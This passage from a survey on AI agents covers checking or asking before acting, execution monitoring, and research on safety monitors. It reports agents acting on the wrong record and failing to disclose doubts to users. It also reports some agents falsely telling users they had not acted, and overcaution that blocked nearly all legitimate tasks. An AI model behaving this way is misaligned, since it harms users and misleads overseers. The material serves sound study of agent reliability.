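The complaint fits the case of the junctions least. The developer had asked for the mirror to be rebuilt, and emptying a test copy is a normal way to begin. Commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for neglecting basic practice and recommended Git, but the same deletion had damaged the project's local Git repository, so Git would have helped only if a copy of the repository had been kept elsewhere. Making the original files read-only would also have protected them, but to see the need for that, the developer would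 have had to realise that emptying the mirror could delete them.

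## Checking or asking before acting

An agent that checked before every action would avoid some of these accidents, but checking takes time, and a plan depends on more conditions than anyone could inspect. Suppose a plan depends on 1,000 conditions, each with an independent 99.9% chance of holding. The chance that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The plan will probably fail, even though worrying about any single condition would seem overcautious.

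At two seconds each, checking all 1,000 conditions would take a little over half an hour. In practice, some conditions are much riskier than others. Suppose ten of them have a 90% chance of holding and the other 990 have a 99.999% chance. Without any checks, the plan succeeds about 35% of the time. An agent that checks only the ten risky conditions, and fixes whatever it finds wrong, succeeds 99% of the time.

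### When a check pays

Let p be the probability that a condition fails, L the loss the agent avoids if it finds out before acting, and c the cost of the check. An agent that doesn't check loses p × L on average, so the check pays when

```
c  <  p × L
```

This assumes that the check always detects the failure. If it detects only half of all failures, it is worth half as much.

Suppose, for example, that an agent is about to delete a folder. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the folder holds the only copy of work that would cost $40,000 to redo, and looking inside costs 10 cents. If the deletion is permanent, the expected loss (p × L) is $40, so the agent should look. If the folder goes to a recycle bin and restoring it would take $5 of somebody's time, the expected loss is half a cent, so looking isn't worth 10 cents.

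But being able to undo an action is worth much less when a mistake can go unnoticed. The recycle bin helps only if somebody notices the wrong deletion before the computer empties it. If there is a 2% chance that nobody does, the average loss from a wrong deletion is 0.98 × $5 + 0.02 × $40,000, or about $805. Then p × L is about 80 cents, and the agent should check after all.

### The look-or-ask standard

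The cost rule requires an estimate of p, which an agent often doesn't have. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a standard based on presuppositions instead of probabilities. A presupposition, in linguistics, is something a speaker takes for granted without saying it. Someone who says "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that there is exactly one such reservation. Listeners normally go along with a presupposition "provided that nobody objects", as the philosopher David Lewis put it. In the paper's account, a search result that shows two reservations can serve as the objection.

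A request can also depend on a claim that the user states, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." To judge either kind of claim, the agent considers every situation that could have produced what it has observed so far:

```
settled:   the claim is true in all of these situations
refuted:   the claim is false in all of them
open:      the claim is true in some and false in others
```

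The standard permits an action only if every claim behind it meets at least one of three conditions:

- The agent has seen that the claim holds, so the evidence settles it.
- The agent has asked the user about the claim, and the user has either resolved the doubt or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while it is still possible to undo the action.

If a search returns two matching reservations, the assumption that there is only one is false, and the agent has to find out which one the user means. If the search returns only the first match and no total, the agent can't tell whether there are others, so it has to ask every time, even when there is only one.

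This is stricter than the cost rule, which would let the agent take the risk if shared names were rare and mistakes had minor consequences. The stricter standard makes more sense when the agent can't estimate how common shared names are, or when a mistake would harm someone other than the user. It also has a precedent in American agency law, which ordinarily gives people no authority to act on an instruction they should realize has conflicting interpretations.

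### A second Sophia Silva

Zhao and colleagues tested agents on 16 tasks like the one about the reservation. The agent could search for records, open one, and take an irreversible action such as cancelling. Its prompt stated only its role. When two records matched, the request gave no way to choose between them, so an agent that acted without asking broke the standard. The researchers ran 36 earlier models and the three newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026, with 80 runs per model for each kind of search result. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted.

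| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of another | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, with this limit stated in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
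| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Earlier agents were much more likely to stop when they saw the second record than when they only saw a count of two. When asked, most could correctly say how many records matched, and several mentioned the number in their reasoning but acted anyway.

An agent that saw the count could have opened the second record with one more search. Earlier agents acted in 8% of the runs where they opened it and 74% of the runs where they didn't. The agents chose whether to look, so some of the difference may reflect how cautious each one was. The newest models opened the second record every time. Raising the reasoning effort of one earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the record from 8% to 95% and cut the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%.

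The newest models still acted without checking when nothing suggested a second record. This is hard to count as a failure, since the tool had the same description as a tool that lists every match.

The researchers also added a line to the prompt telling agents to act only within what the user's words authorized, and to ask if several records matched or if a record contradicted the user. With this line, when the search gave a count of two, the earlier agents acted 9% of the time, down from 54%. But only seven of the 36 became selective. Another 16 mostly refused to act even when the search listed every match and there was only one.

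### When the user is wrong

In another set of tasks, the user wrongly said that a record was empty or unused. For example, a folder that the user called empty contained one file. The next table compares how often agents acted in these tasks and in the reservation tasks. It covers earlier agents that acted reliably when nothing was wrong.

| Request | Acted when nothing was wrong | Acted when a count showed a file or a second match |
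|---|---|---|
| "Delete the folder" | 83% | 67% |
| "Delete the folder. It is empty." | 95% | 28% |
| "Cancel the reservation" | 97% | 65% |
| "Cancel the reservation. There is only one." | 98% | 78% |

Telling the agents that the folder was empty made them more careful, because they checked the claim against the folder's record, but telling them that there was only one reservation made them less careful. When the user said there was only one reservation, one model, GLM-4.7, opened the second in 5% of runs, down from 79%, and the share of runs in which it acted rose from 9% to 95%.

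Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a user's claim about the record they are about to change, but trust claims about other records unless they can see those records. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks also differ in subject and wording. The newest models never acted on a false claim in either set.

### An undo tool without disclosure

Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents. They stated in the tool's description that the agent could undo the action, and they gave the agent another tool for doing so. Several agents that had held back now acted more often, which is reasonable if mistakes are less harmful.

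However, most agents didn't tell the user about the doubt. Of the 12 agents that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 mentioned another match in at most half of those runs. A user who doesn't know about the other reservation has no reason to reverse the cancellation. As in the recycle-bin example, the undo tool is much less useful if nobody learns of the mistake in time.

### The wrong customer

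The same problem can arise in customer service. In tau-bench, a benchmark where an agent helps simulated customers, the shop has a tool that finds an account by name and zip code. The tool returns the first match and doesn't indicate whether there are others. No two customers in the original data share both details, so the benchmark can't expose this flaw. For 87 tasks, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code, then ran 13 earlier agents.

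When the tool returned the other customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. Both models had made no mistakes when a search gave a count, but this tool didn't give one.

The researchers compared this tool with three replacements. In this comparison, the simulated customer knew their own street address and would give it if asked. The figures for the first three tools are averages over both orders of the two customers.

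| What the tool does | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns both matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns an account only if the street also matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Agents completed 66.0% of tasks when only one customer had that name, so the street check did not reduce task completion. Partly hiding the addresses had a drawback that is not shown in the table. When asking which address was right, the agent named the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where this could happen.

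The street check produced zeros because, by design, it never shows the agent the other account. Zhao and colleagues didn't test it with customers who lied about their street or didn't know it. A real shop would also need a way to confirm a customer's identity, because other people may know the customer's address.

### What care alone cannot do

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any agent can do. Take two worlds that are the same except that one has a single matching reservation and the other has two. Suppose the agent gets the same request in both, and nothing it is allowed to look up differs between them. Then

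```
P(agent acts before asking, one reservation)
      =  P(agent acts before asking, two reservations)
```

The proof goes one step at a time. An agent chooses its next move from what it has seen so far. At the start, it has seen the same things in both worlds, so each possible move is as likely in one world as in the other. If the move is a lookup, the results have the same probabilities in both worlds, so the agent's evidence still doesn't distinguish them. This continues until the agent acts or asks, so it acts at the same rate in both worlds. If the worlds look slightly different, the acting rates can differ only slightly. For example, if the probability of every set of possible observations differs by at most three percentage points between the worlds, the acting rates also differ by at most three points.

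If the two worlds look the same, any added safeguard, such as a line in the prompt or a second program that reviews each action, reduces acting equally in both. A safeguard that stops the agent from cancelling the wrong reservation will therefore stop it equally often when there is only one reservation. The experiments fit this well. When the search showed only the first match, the extra line in the prompt made many agents more hesitant, but each agent's acting rate with two records stayed within nine points of its rate with one.

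More reasoning and further training also can't give an agent evidence that its lookups don't provide, but they can make it use the lookups it already has, as longer reasoning did for gpt-oss-120b. The cleanup script's failure to detect the Windows junctions was avoidable, since the script could have looked for them. But if no permitted lookup distinguishes the two cases, somebody has to provide a better tool, or the agent has to ask.

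An agent can always ask, but asking may be a burden. If one customer in 1,000 shares a name with another, an agent that can't tell when a name is shared has to ask 999 unnecessary questions for every necessary one. By the cost rule, asking is worthwhile only if the burden of each question is less than a thousandth of the loss it could prevent.

Making agents more cautious can keep them from doing legitimate work. In one tau-bench experiment, the tool always warned that other customers might match, and a sentence added to the shop's policy told agents not to rely on a name and zip code after such a warning. This stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol from changing the wrong account, but it also stopped them from changing almost any account. When only one customer matched, they completed 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67.

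The answer to a question also has to show which of the two cases is true. In other conversations, the two models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed a reply that couldn't have shown whose account it was.

### Reading before writing

Agents often act without checking, even when they could check. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that change something in their environment before reading what they need to know. In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already holds three other items, and the agent places the order without checking the cart.

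Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text. In "incomplete" failures, the agent never obtained the information it needed. For example, an agent asked to delete a payment card from every app deleted it from one and assumed that no other app stored it. In "overlooked" failures, the agent already had the information but acted against it.

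| | Incomplete | Overlooked | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| ALFWorld | 27% | 67% | 7% |

The samples are small, and a language model classified the AppWorld failures. Still, the overlooked cases suggest that gathering more information isn't enough if the agent ignores it.

ACCORD adds a second agent that checks every write before it runs. This agent receives the task, the history and the proposed action. It looks for relevant facts in the history and can make read-only calls to find missing ones. If it finds a conflict, it blocks the action and adds the evidence, but not its own opinion, to the first agent's history. The first agent then proposes another action. ACCORD also instructs the first agent, in its prompt, to explore the environment and inspect contents instead of guessing them.

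On AppWorld's harder tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude-4.5-sonnet's from 73.4% to 84.2%. On ALFWorld, it raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 70.6% to 78.0%. Asking the model to criticize and refine its own actions made it slightly worse on both benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues found that the model often rejected good actions because of wrong assumptions about the environment.

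Much of the gain comes from the added instructions rather than the second agent. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the instructions alone raised GPT-5-mini's score to 60.4%, and the second agent added 2.2 points. On the easier tasks, the instructions raised the score from 63.7% to 72.0%, and the second agent raised it to 78.0%. The second agent also requires extra model calls for every write, so the instructions alone may be the better choice for many tasks. Neither helps when the available lookups don't reveal the relevant fact.

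### Whether agents ask when they should

Several recent benchmarks measure whether agents ask or hold back at the right times. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that models could usually do and added faults to the requests, such as false premises and missing values. On operating-system and database tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 91% to 58% with a false premise and to 46% with a missing value. When a request had either fault and a high-risk action was available, agents took such an action without first asking for clarification in over 70% of cases.

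Letting agents ask a simulated user questions helped on these tasks, especially when a value was missing. But it lowered success on tasks that used online services. Some agents stopped formatting their calls to the services correctly once they could also hold a conversation, while others mistook a technical error for a problem with the request and gave up. Agents did worst when the simulated user avoided giving details.

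The cost rule implies that agents should be most careful with actions that are hard to reverse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that they are. The paper uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change, such as a conflicting record, means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

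The best of 17 models got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should act, but correctly held back in only 59% of the tasks where they should not. They held back no more reliably when the task would change something (58.5%) than when it only asked for information (61.8%). *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that coding agents given vague instructions barely changed their behavior based on how much damage an action could do. These tests predate the newest models, which were far more careful about the second reservation.

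When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, the agent had seen it in a tool's output before acting in 74% of failures. These failures resemble ACCORD's overlooked failures. In about 3% of the runs where agents should have held back, they acted and then told the user that they hadn't.

Agents are also more likely to ask about some gaps than others. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed either the goal, the context or the restrictions from 48 tasks and ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They used the same agents' results with full instructions to estimate how well the agents would have done if someone had answered their questions.

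| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered their questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal usually stops the work, which gives the agent a reason to ask. Agents can finish without knowing about a restriction, so when restrictions were missing, they finished as often as before but broke rules they didn't know about. Real users also leave out such rules, and answering the questions that agents currently ask would rarely reveal them, though it is somewhat unfair to mark an agent down for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned. If nothing in the task hints at the rule, the agent can discover it only by asking about restrictions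 every time.

Asking more often won't help much if the questions are poor. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. In information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said.

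Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method that led an agent to ask questions on 85.6% of vague instructions and to judge correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. The harness also affects how often an agent asks. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the same model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness but in only 10.5% in another, where it tended to do a trial run and stop without asking.

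## Noticing a failed assumption while a plan runs

An agent with a long plan has to keep checking its assumptions as it goes, because one that held at the start can fail later. AI researchers call this execution monitoring. Munson (1971) argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that a robot's software can't fully model its surroundings, so the robot has to monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

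### Shakey's plan executor

The robot Shakey used STRIPS to make plans and a second program, PLANEX, to carry them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the first version of PLANEX. PLANEX works backwards from the goal to find a "kernel" for each point in the plan, which is the set of conditions that the rest of the plan needs. The kernel before an action contains the action's preconditions, plus everything in the next kernel that the action won't bring about.

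For the plan to take a parcel across the river, the kernels look like this:

| Point in the plan | What the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Before loading | parcel on near bank, boat at near bank, robot in boat |
| Before rowing | parcel in boat, boat at near bank, robot in boat |
| Before unloading | parcel in boat, boat at far bank |
| At the end | parcel on far bank |

Rowing doesn't require the parcel to be in the boat, but unloading does, so the kernel before rowing includes that condition. Suppose somebody lifts the parcel back onto the bank after the robot has loaded it. An executor that checked only the next action's preconditions would row across without it. PLANEX would load the parcel again, provided the robot had seen that it was back on the bank.

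Before each step, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. If the goal is already true, it stops. Otherwise it finds the latest kernel that is true and carries out the action that follows. As a result, it skips steps that have become unnecessary and repeats steps that have failed. If no kernel is true, STRIPS looks for a short plan that makes one of them true, and the robot then rejoins the original plan.

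In Fikes's worked example, the robot has to push three boxes together, but its model has the first box in the wrong place, omits another box that is in the way, and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. It then finds nothing where the first box should be, takes another picture, and finds the box already next to the second one, so it skips the first push. When it reaches the closed door, no kernel is true, and STRIPS finds a route through two other doors.

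In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) made the executor, PLANEX, more flexible by replacing the names of particular objects in a plan with variables. If the plan is to push a box under a window and the robot finds a different box already there, PLANEX can use that one.

According to Fikes, the method guarantees that the rest of the plan will achieve the goal if every condition in a kernel is true and every action has the effects in its description. The qualification problem arises with the requirement about effects. The kernels contain only statements that STRIPS used to prove that the plan would work, and since none of those statements were about oars, the kernels contain nothing about oars either.

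PLANEX can still detect a missing oar indirectly, because the boat won't reach the far bank. Checking an effect covers everything that could prevent it, including causes that nobody thought of. But the robot has to observe the effect, and it failed to do so in the foggy crossing. Kernels also leave out harm that is unrelated to the goal. The script that emptied the mirror through Windows junctions had its intended effect, so this kind of monitor would have reported success.

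An agent can also detect a failure without identifying its cause. If an oar is missing, all the stated conditions for rowing still hold, so PLANEX would try to row again, and Fikes's procedure sets no limit on the number of attempts.

### Explaining a failed action

An agent that looks for the reason an action failed can avoid repeating an action that cannot work. In *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, Martin and Thielscher built this search into FLUX, a programming language for agents. A FLUX agent plans on the default assumption that nothing abnormal will interfere. If an action fails, the agent looks for a single default whose being false would explain all its observations. It adds this explanation to its description of the world and makes a new plan. As in Thielscher's theory, the designer ranks the possible explanations, and FLUX tries the more likely ones first. The method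 needs no extra computation when nothing fails.

Martin and Thielscher tested the system on a Lego robot that delivered objects between offices on a cardboard floor plan, following black lines and counting bright markers. In one run, the program inferred from a surprising observation that the robot had missed a marker much earlier. It then worked out the robot's actual position and planned a new route. A monitor that attributed failures only to the latest action would have misidentified the cause.

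FLUX can choose only among abnormalities that the designer has declared, and the Lego task had two kinds. If Robbie's power fails and the program covers only gripper problems and stuck blocks, it will attribute the failure to one of those or find no explanation. The search also starts only after the agent has noticed a failure, so FLUX can't explain failures that the agent misses.

*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a later monitor that assumes new information arrives already expressed as predicates, the statements its planner reasons with. So it leaves out the work of turning a camera image into predicates, and it can't respond to anything the designer provided no predicate for.

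### Programs that check their own assumptions

Language models can now write both a program and its checks, and they may think of conditions that a human designer would miss. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested this in five domains:

- **Seaquest**, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers.
- **Kangaroo**, another arcade game.
- **Craftax**, an open-ended survival game.
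- **Service autoscaling**, where a program adds and removes simulated servers as traffic changes.
- **AppWorld**, where a program compiles a daily report from several apps.

Agents built on up to seven models wrote programs, ran them, studied the failures and revised the code. The finished programs ran without calling a model. Most results are for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 sol.

In some program formats, the instructions told the agent to write down each assumption a rule relies on, with a check that runs at every step. A check can confirm the assumption, contradict it, or do neither. In most domains, the program raises an alarm once checks have contradicted an assumption at least three times and more often than they have confirmed it.

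The researchers then changed the environment, for example by making new servers take fifteen minutes to start instead of three, or by swapping sender and receiver in a payment app's lists. Separate model sessions wrote all but nine of the changes without seeing the programs or their checks. A program failed if it kept less than half of its original performance while the task was still possible.

Cao and colleagues compared the programs' own checks with two outside detectors, each of which used 20 normal runs as a reference. One, the outcome rule, raises an alarm when successes, such as rescues, fall below half their usual number. The other, the general monitor, learns the normal ranges of many statistics and raises an alarm when a run falls outside them. The table shows the share of Codex's failures that each one missed.

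| Domain | Failures | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | – | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outcome rule has no figure for AppWorld because the program can't check whether its report is correct. Other models did no better than Codex overall. Six of them missed 65% of failures in service autoscaling, and three open models missed 82% in AppWorld.

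The general monitor detects any change, harmful or not. In the first three domains, it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. The outcome rule did so in at most 11% of these cases, and the programs' own checks in 8% to 23%. When nothing had changed, the two outside detectors rarely raised an alarm in these domains, but the programs' own checks did so in 21% of Seaquest games.

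The apparent success of the programs' own checks in Craftax is based on only eight failures from three programs. The checks also raised an alarm in 32% of the cases where the program still worked. The general monitor was useless there, since it raised an alarm on 68% of unchanged days.

The miss rates are uncertain elsewhere too, because there were few programs and a handful of changes caused most of the failures. When Cao and colleagues pooled all the programs written under the standard instructions, only AppWorld had a 95% interval above 50%, from 73% to 93%, while Kangaroo's ran from 8% to 100%. The comparison with the outcome rule is more convincing, because that one-line rule did far better on the same failures.

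The agents could usually repair failures that their checks had missed. The researchers called the agent that had written each failed program, without telling it what had changed. Codex repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld, including failures in programs written without any checks. The repaired Seaquest programs went from 5% to 81% of their original performance. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, mostly failed to repair their service-autoscaling programs, so better checks would help them less.

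### The divers that swam away

One Codex program for Seaquest steered towards divers to pick them up. Its author had written down the assumption that touching a visible diver adds one to the number on board, if there is room. The check on this assumption could pass or fail only when the submarine was touching the diver it was chasing.

One of the changes made nearby divers turn and swim away. The submarine kept chasing them but never touched one, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero, and the program raised no alarm in any of the ten games.

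The written assumption was still true, but the program also assumed that chasing a diver leads to touching it, which its author had neither stated nor checked. The failure was easy to see in the records. The number of divers on board had stopped changing, and this statistic left its normal range by step 1,500 of the first game.

Cao and colleagues tested whether such gaps explained most of the misses by keeping the programs fixed and adding checks on other relations. Each relation was one statistic of one recorded variable, such as how often the number of divers on board changes.

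| Checks | Seaquest | Service autoscaling | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's own | 52% missed | 65% | 48% |
| With relations known to reveal the change | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| With as many unrelated relations | 50% | 63% | 48% |
| With 32 random relations | 4% | 4% | 15% |

The checks missed failures mainly because they covered too few relations. Nobody had to guess the right relation in advance, since 32 random ones were enough. But the experiment had a ready-made list of statistics and 20 normal runs for learning their ranges, and the original checks had neither. The experiment shows that the records contained signs of failure, but getting an agent to look for them is harder.

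The existing checks caught more failures when the researchers counted confirmations as well as contradictions. They first recorded how often each Seaquest check was normally contradicted and raised an alarm when the count was unusual, but this still missed 61% of failures. Doing the same for confirmations as well reduced the misses to 15%, with few false alarms. In the diver example, confirmations had dropped to zero. A check that is no longer either confirmed or contradicted may therefore be a sign that something it depends on has changed.

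### Telling the author what the checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions didn't say that the program would run unattended or that a failed check would call its author back. For a new set of programs, Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that the game might change without notice and that only a broken assumption could bring the author back to repair the program.

| Author and task | Missed with standard instructions | Missed with the added paragraph |
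|---|---|---|
| Codex, Seaquest | 69% | 6% |
| Codex, AppWorld | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld | 94% | 84% |
| gemma-4-31B, AppWorld | 86% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, AppWorld | 51% | 87% |

All 16 of the new Codex programs for Seaquest, but none of the 16 standard ones, included a deadline for making progress, such as delivering a full load of divers within a certain time. Without these deadlines, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures, so their other checks were no better than before. In AppWorld, where the program can't check whether it succeeded, Codex compared different ways of getting the same information, such as checking that a filtered search returned the same records as filtering the full list.

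The open models didn't do the same. Half of Mistral's programs raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed, so its 51% under the standard instructions isn't a sign of good checks.

Cao and colleagues attribute Codex's improvement to knowing the purpose of the checks. But the paragraph also told Codex to write assumptions that would fail when the program could no longer achieve its mission, "whatever the reason", which is close to an instruction to check the outcome. The AppWorld instructions had already explained that the program would run unattended and that a failed check would raise an alarm, yet Codex's checks there missed nearly everything. Being told what to check may therefore have helped Codex as much as knowing the purpose.

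Simply asking for more checks didn't work. When the researchers told Codex to build separate monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors caught every Seaquest failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged games.

### What an unreported failure costs

Cao and colleagues used their recorded runs to reconstruct ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. An alarm could call the agent for at most one repair session. For deployments in which the program failed, the table gives total success over the ten days as a share of what the original program would have achieved had the environment not changed.

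| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer, while keeping the program's own checks, would add only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in service autoscaling. In AppWorld, the standard programs' checks gave a value of 0.36, barely above the 0.33 for no call. The programs written with the added paragraph reached 0.90.

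Some of the Seaquest loss comes from allowing only one repair session. In 24 of 61 deployments, a false alarm used up the session before anything had changed. If early calls had not used up the session, the programs' own checks would have reached 0.60.

Needless calls can also outweigh the benefits of a sensitive monitor. In service autoscaling, if each session takes a day's work, the general monitor's calls are a net loss when the program still works. Across harmful and harmless changes together, the monitor remains better than the programs' own checks until a session takes 3.7 days' work. That threshold depends on how often the changes in the test were harmful, so the outcome rule might work better for a service whose environment changes often but harmlessly.

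### Changes between the check and the action

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Programmers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from web browsing. An agent looks at a page and takes several seconds to decide where to click. Meanwhile an advert loads over that spot, and the click opens the advert. Similarly, a price may rise after the agent reads it but before it presses the button to buy.

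The researchers found that such problems were widespread among ten open-source browser agents. Their remedy monitors the page while the agent is thinking and cancels the action if something relevant has changed. This shortens the gap between checking the page and clicking from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't eliminate the gap, because browsers offer no single operation that does both.

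Many databases do have such an operation, called a conditional write, which makes a change only if a given condition still holds. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines which condition an agent should use. The agent could require that nothing it read has changed, or it could test only the condition that the action needs. Suppose an agent may book a hotel room for up to $100, and the price falls from $90 to $80 before it books. The first rule would stop the booking and the second would allow it. But the second rule works only if somebody has stated every condition that matters, while the first can also protect against unstated ones if they concern something the agent has read.

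*CoAgent* (2026) notes that old readings also stay in a language-model agent's input. In *STT-Arena* (2026), which tests agents in changing environments, agents often kept retrying the old plan with almost the same tool calls instead of checking what had changed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) introduced 66 tasks for studying the gap between an agent's check and the action that relies on it. Its remedies included rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes, and merging a check and an action into one tool. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the remedies together reduced the share of runs with such a gap only from 12% to 8%.

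*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) finds that an agent acting without reasoning first could take an unsafe action even when its prompt contained the correct current state. A monitor that only adds a correction to the agent's input therefore provides less protection than one that can block the action.

### Conditions written for every step

Agents often follow a workflow, a set of steps with written instructions for each. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to add preconditions and postconditions to every step. It then uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to test whether earlier steps establish everything later steps need.

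In one workflow for fixing software, a step had to use evidence from an earlier step but was set up to run without access to the earlier conversation. Each instruction made sense by itself, so a person could easily have overlooked the problem. Lean found it before the workflow ran.

This test assumes that each step achieves its postconditions, as does Fikes's guarantee for PLANEX. After a run, the system checks the postconditions against the record to find where the assumption failed. In one case, it traced a failure to a step that had accepted a fix even though tests were still failing. A language model rewrote the step's instructions, and the next attempt succeeded.

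The 12 workflows in the main experiments contained 1,460 stated conditions. Lean or another program could check 1,302 of them, or 89%. A language model had to judge the other 158, such as whether there was enough evidence that a fix was complete. The researchers reviewed the conditions by hand and found 36 that were wrong, nearly all too permissive. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed.

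Workflows that passed the test before running also performed better. Averaged over five models, they solved 58% of hard software problems, while those that failed solved 43%. Each group contained only three workflows, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Repairing a failed workflow gives better evidence of cause because the rest of the workflow stays the same. Giving the steps of one failed workflow access to the earlier conversation raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 52% to 62%.

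The 89% is a share of the conditions the language model wrote down. A workflow can pass every check and still depend on a condition that isn't among the 1,460, as the submarine depended on divers staying within reach.

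## Planning with the assumptions written down

Designers often know that a planner's model is incomplete, and roughly where. Someone describing the `row` action may suspect that a heavy load stops the boat. Listing a light load as a precondition could rule out a plan that would have worked, while leaving it out makes it a background assumption. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) proposes recording it as a possible precondition instead.

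### Possible preconditions

In their example, a robot uses a gripper to move light and heavy balls between rooms. The designer suspects a fault that would keep the gripper from lifting heavy balls, so the designer gives the `pick-up` action a possible precondition that the ball is light. The designer can also add a probability that this precondition is real, which is one half by default. Actions can have possible effects too. For example, an uncleaned gripper may make the ball dirty.

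A completion is a model in which each possible precondition and effect is either included or left out. With K possible preconditions and effects, there are 2ᴷ completions. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal.

Suppose a robot has to get a heavy parcel across a river at night. It can row the parcel across or carry it over a footbridge. The designer is unsure whether rowing needs daylight, whether rowing needs a light parcel, and whether carrying needs a light parcel. Each of these preconditions may or may not be real, so there are 2³ = 8 completions. Any precondition that is real will prevent its action, because it is dark and the parcel is heavy.

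| | Rowing needs daylight | Rowing needs a light parcel | Carrying needs a light parcel | Plan 1: row | Plan 2: row, then carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | fails | fails |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | fails | succeeds |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | fails | fails |
| 4 | yes | no | no | fails | succeeds |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | fails | fails |
| 6 | no | yes | no | fails | succeeds |
| 7 | no | no | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
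| 8 | no | no | no | succeeds | succeeds |

If all eight are equally likely, plan 1 has a robustness of 25% and plan 2 has 62.5%. If the designer thinks there is only a 10% chance that rowing needs daylight, the figures rise to 45% and 72.5%.

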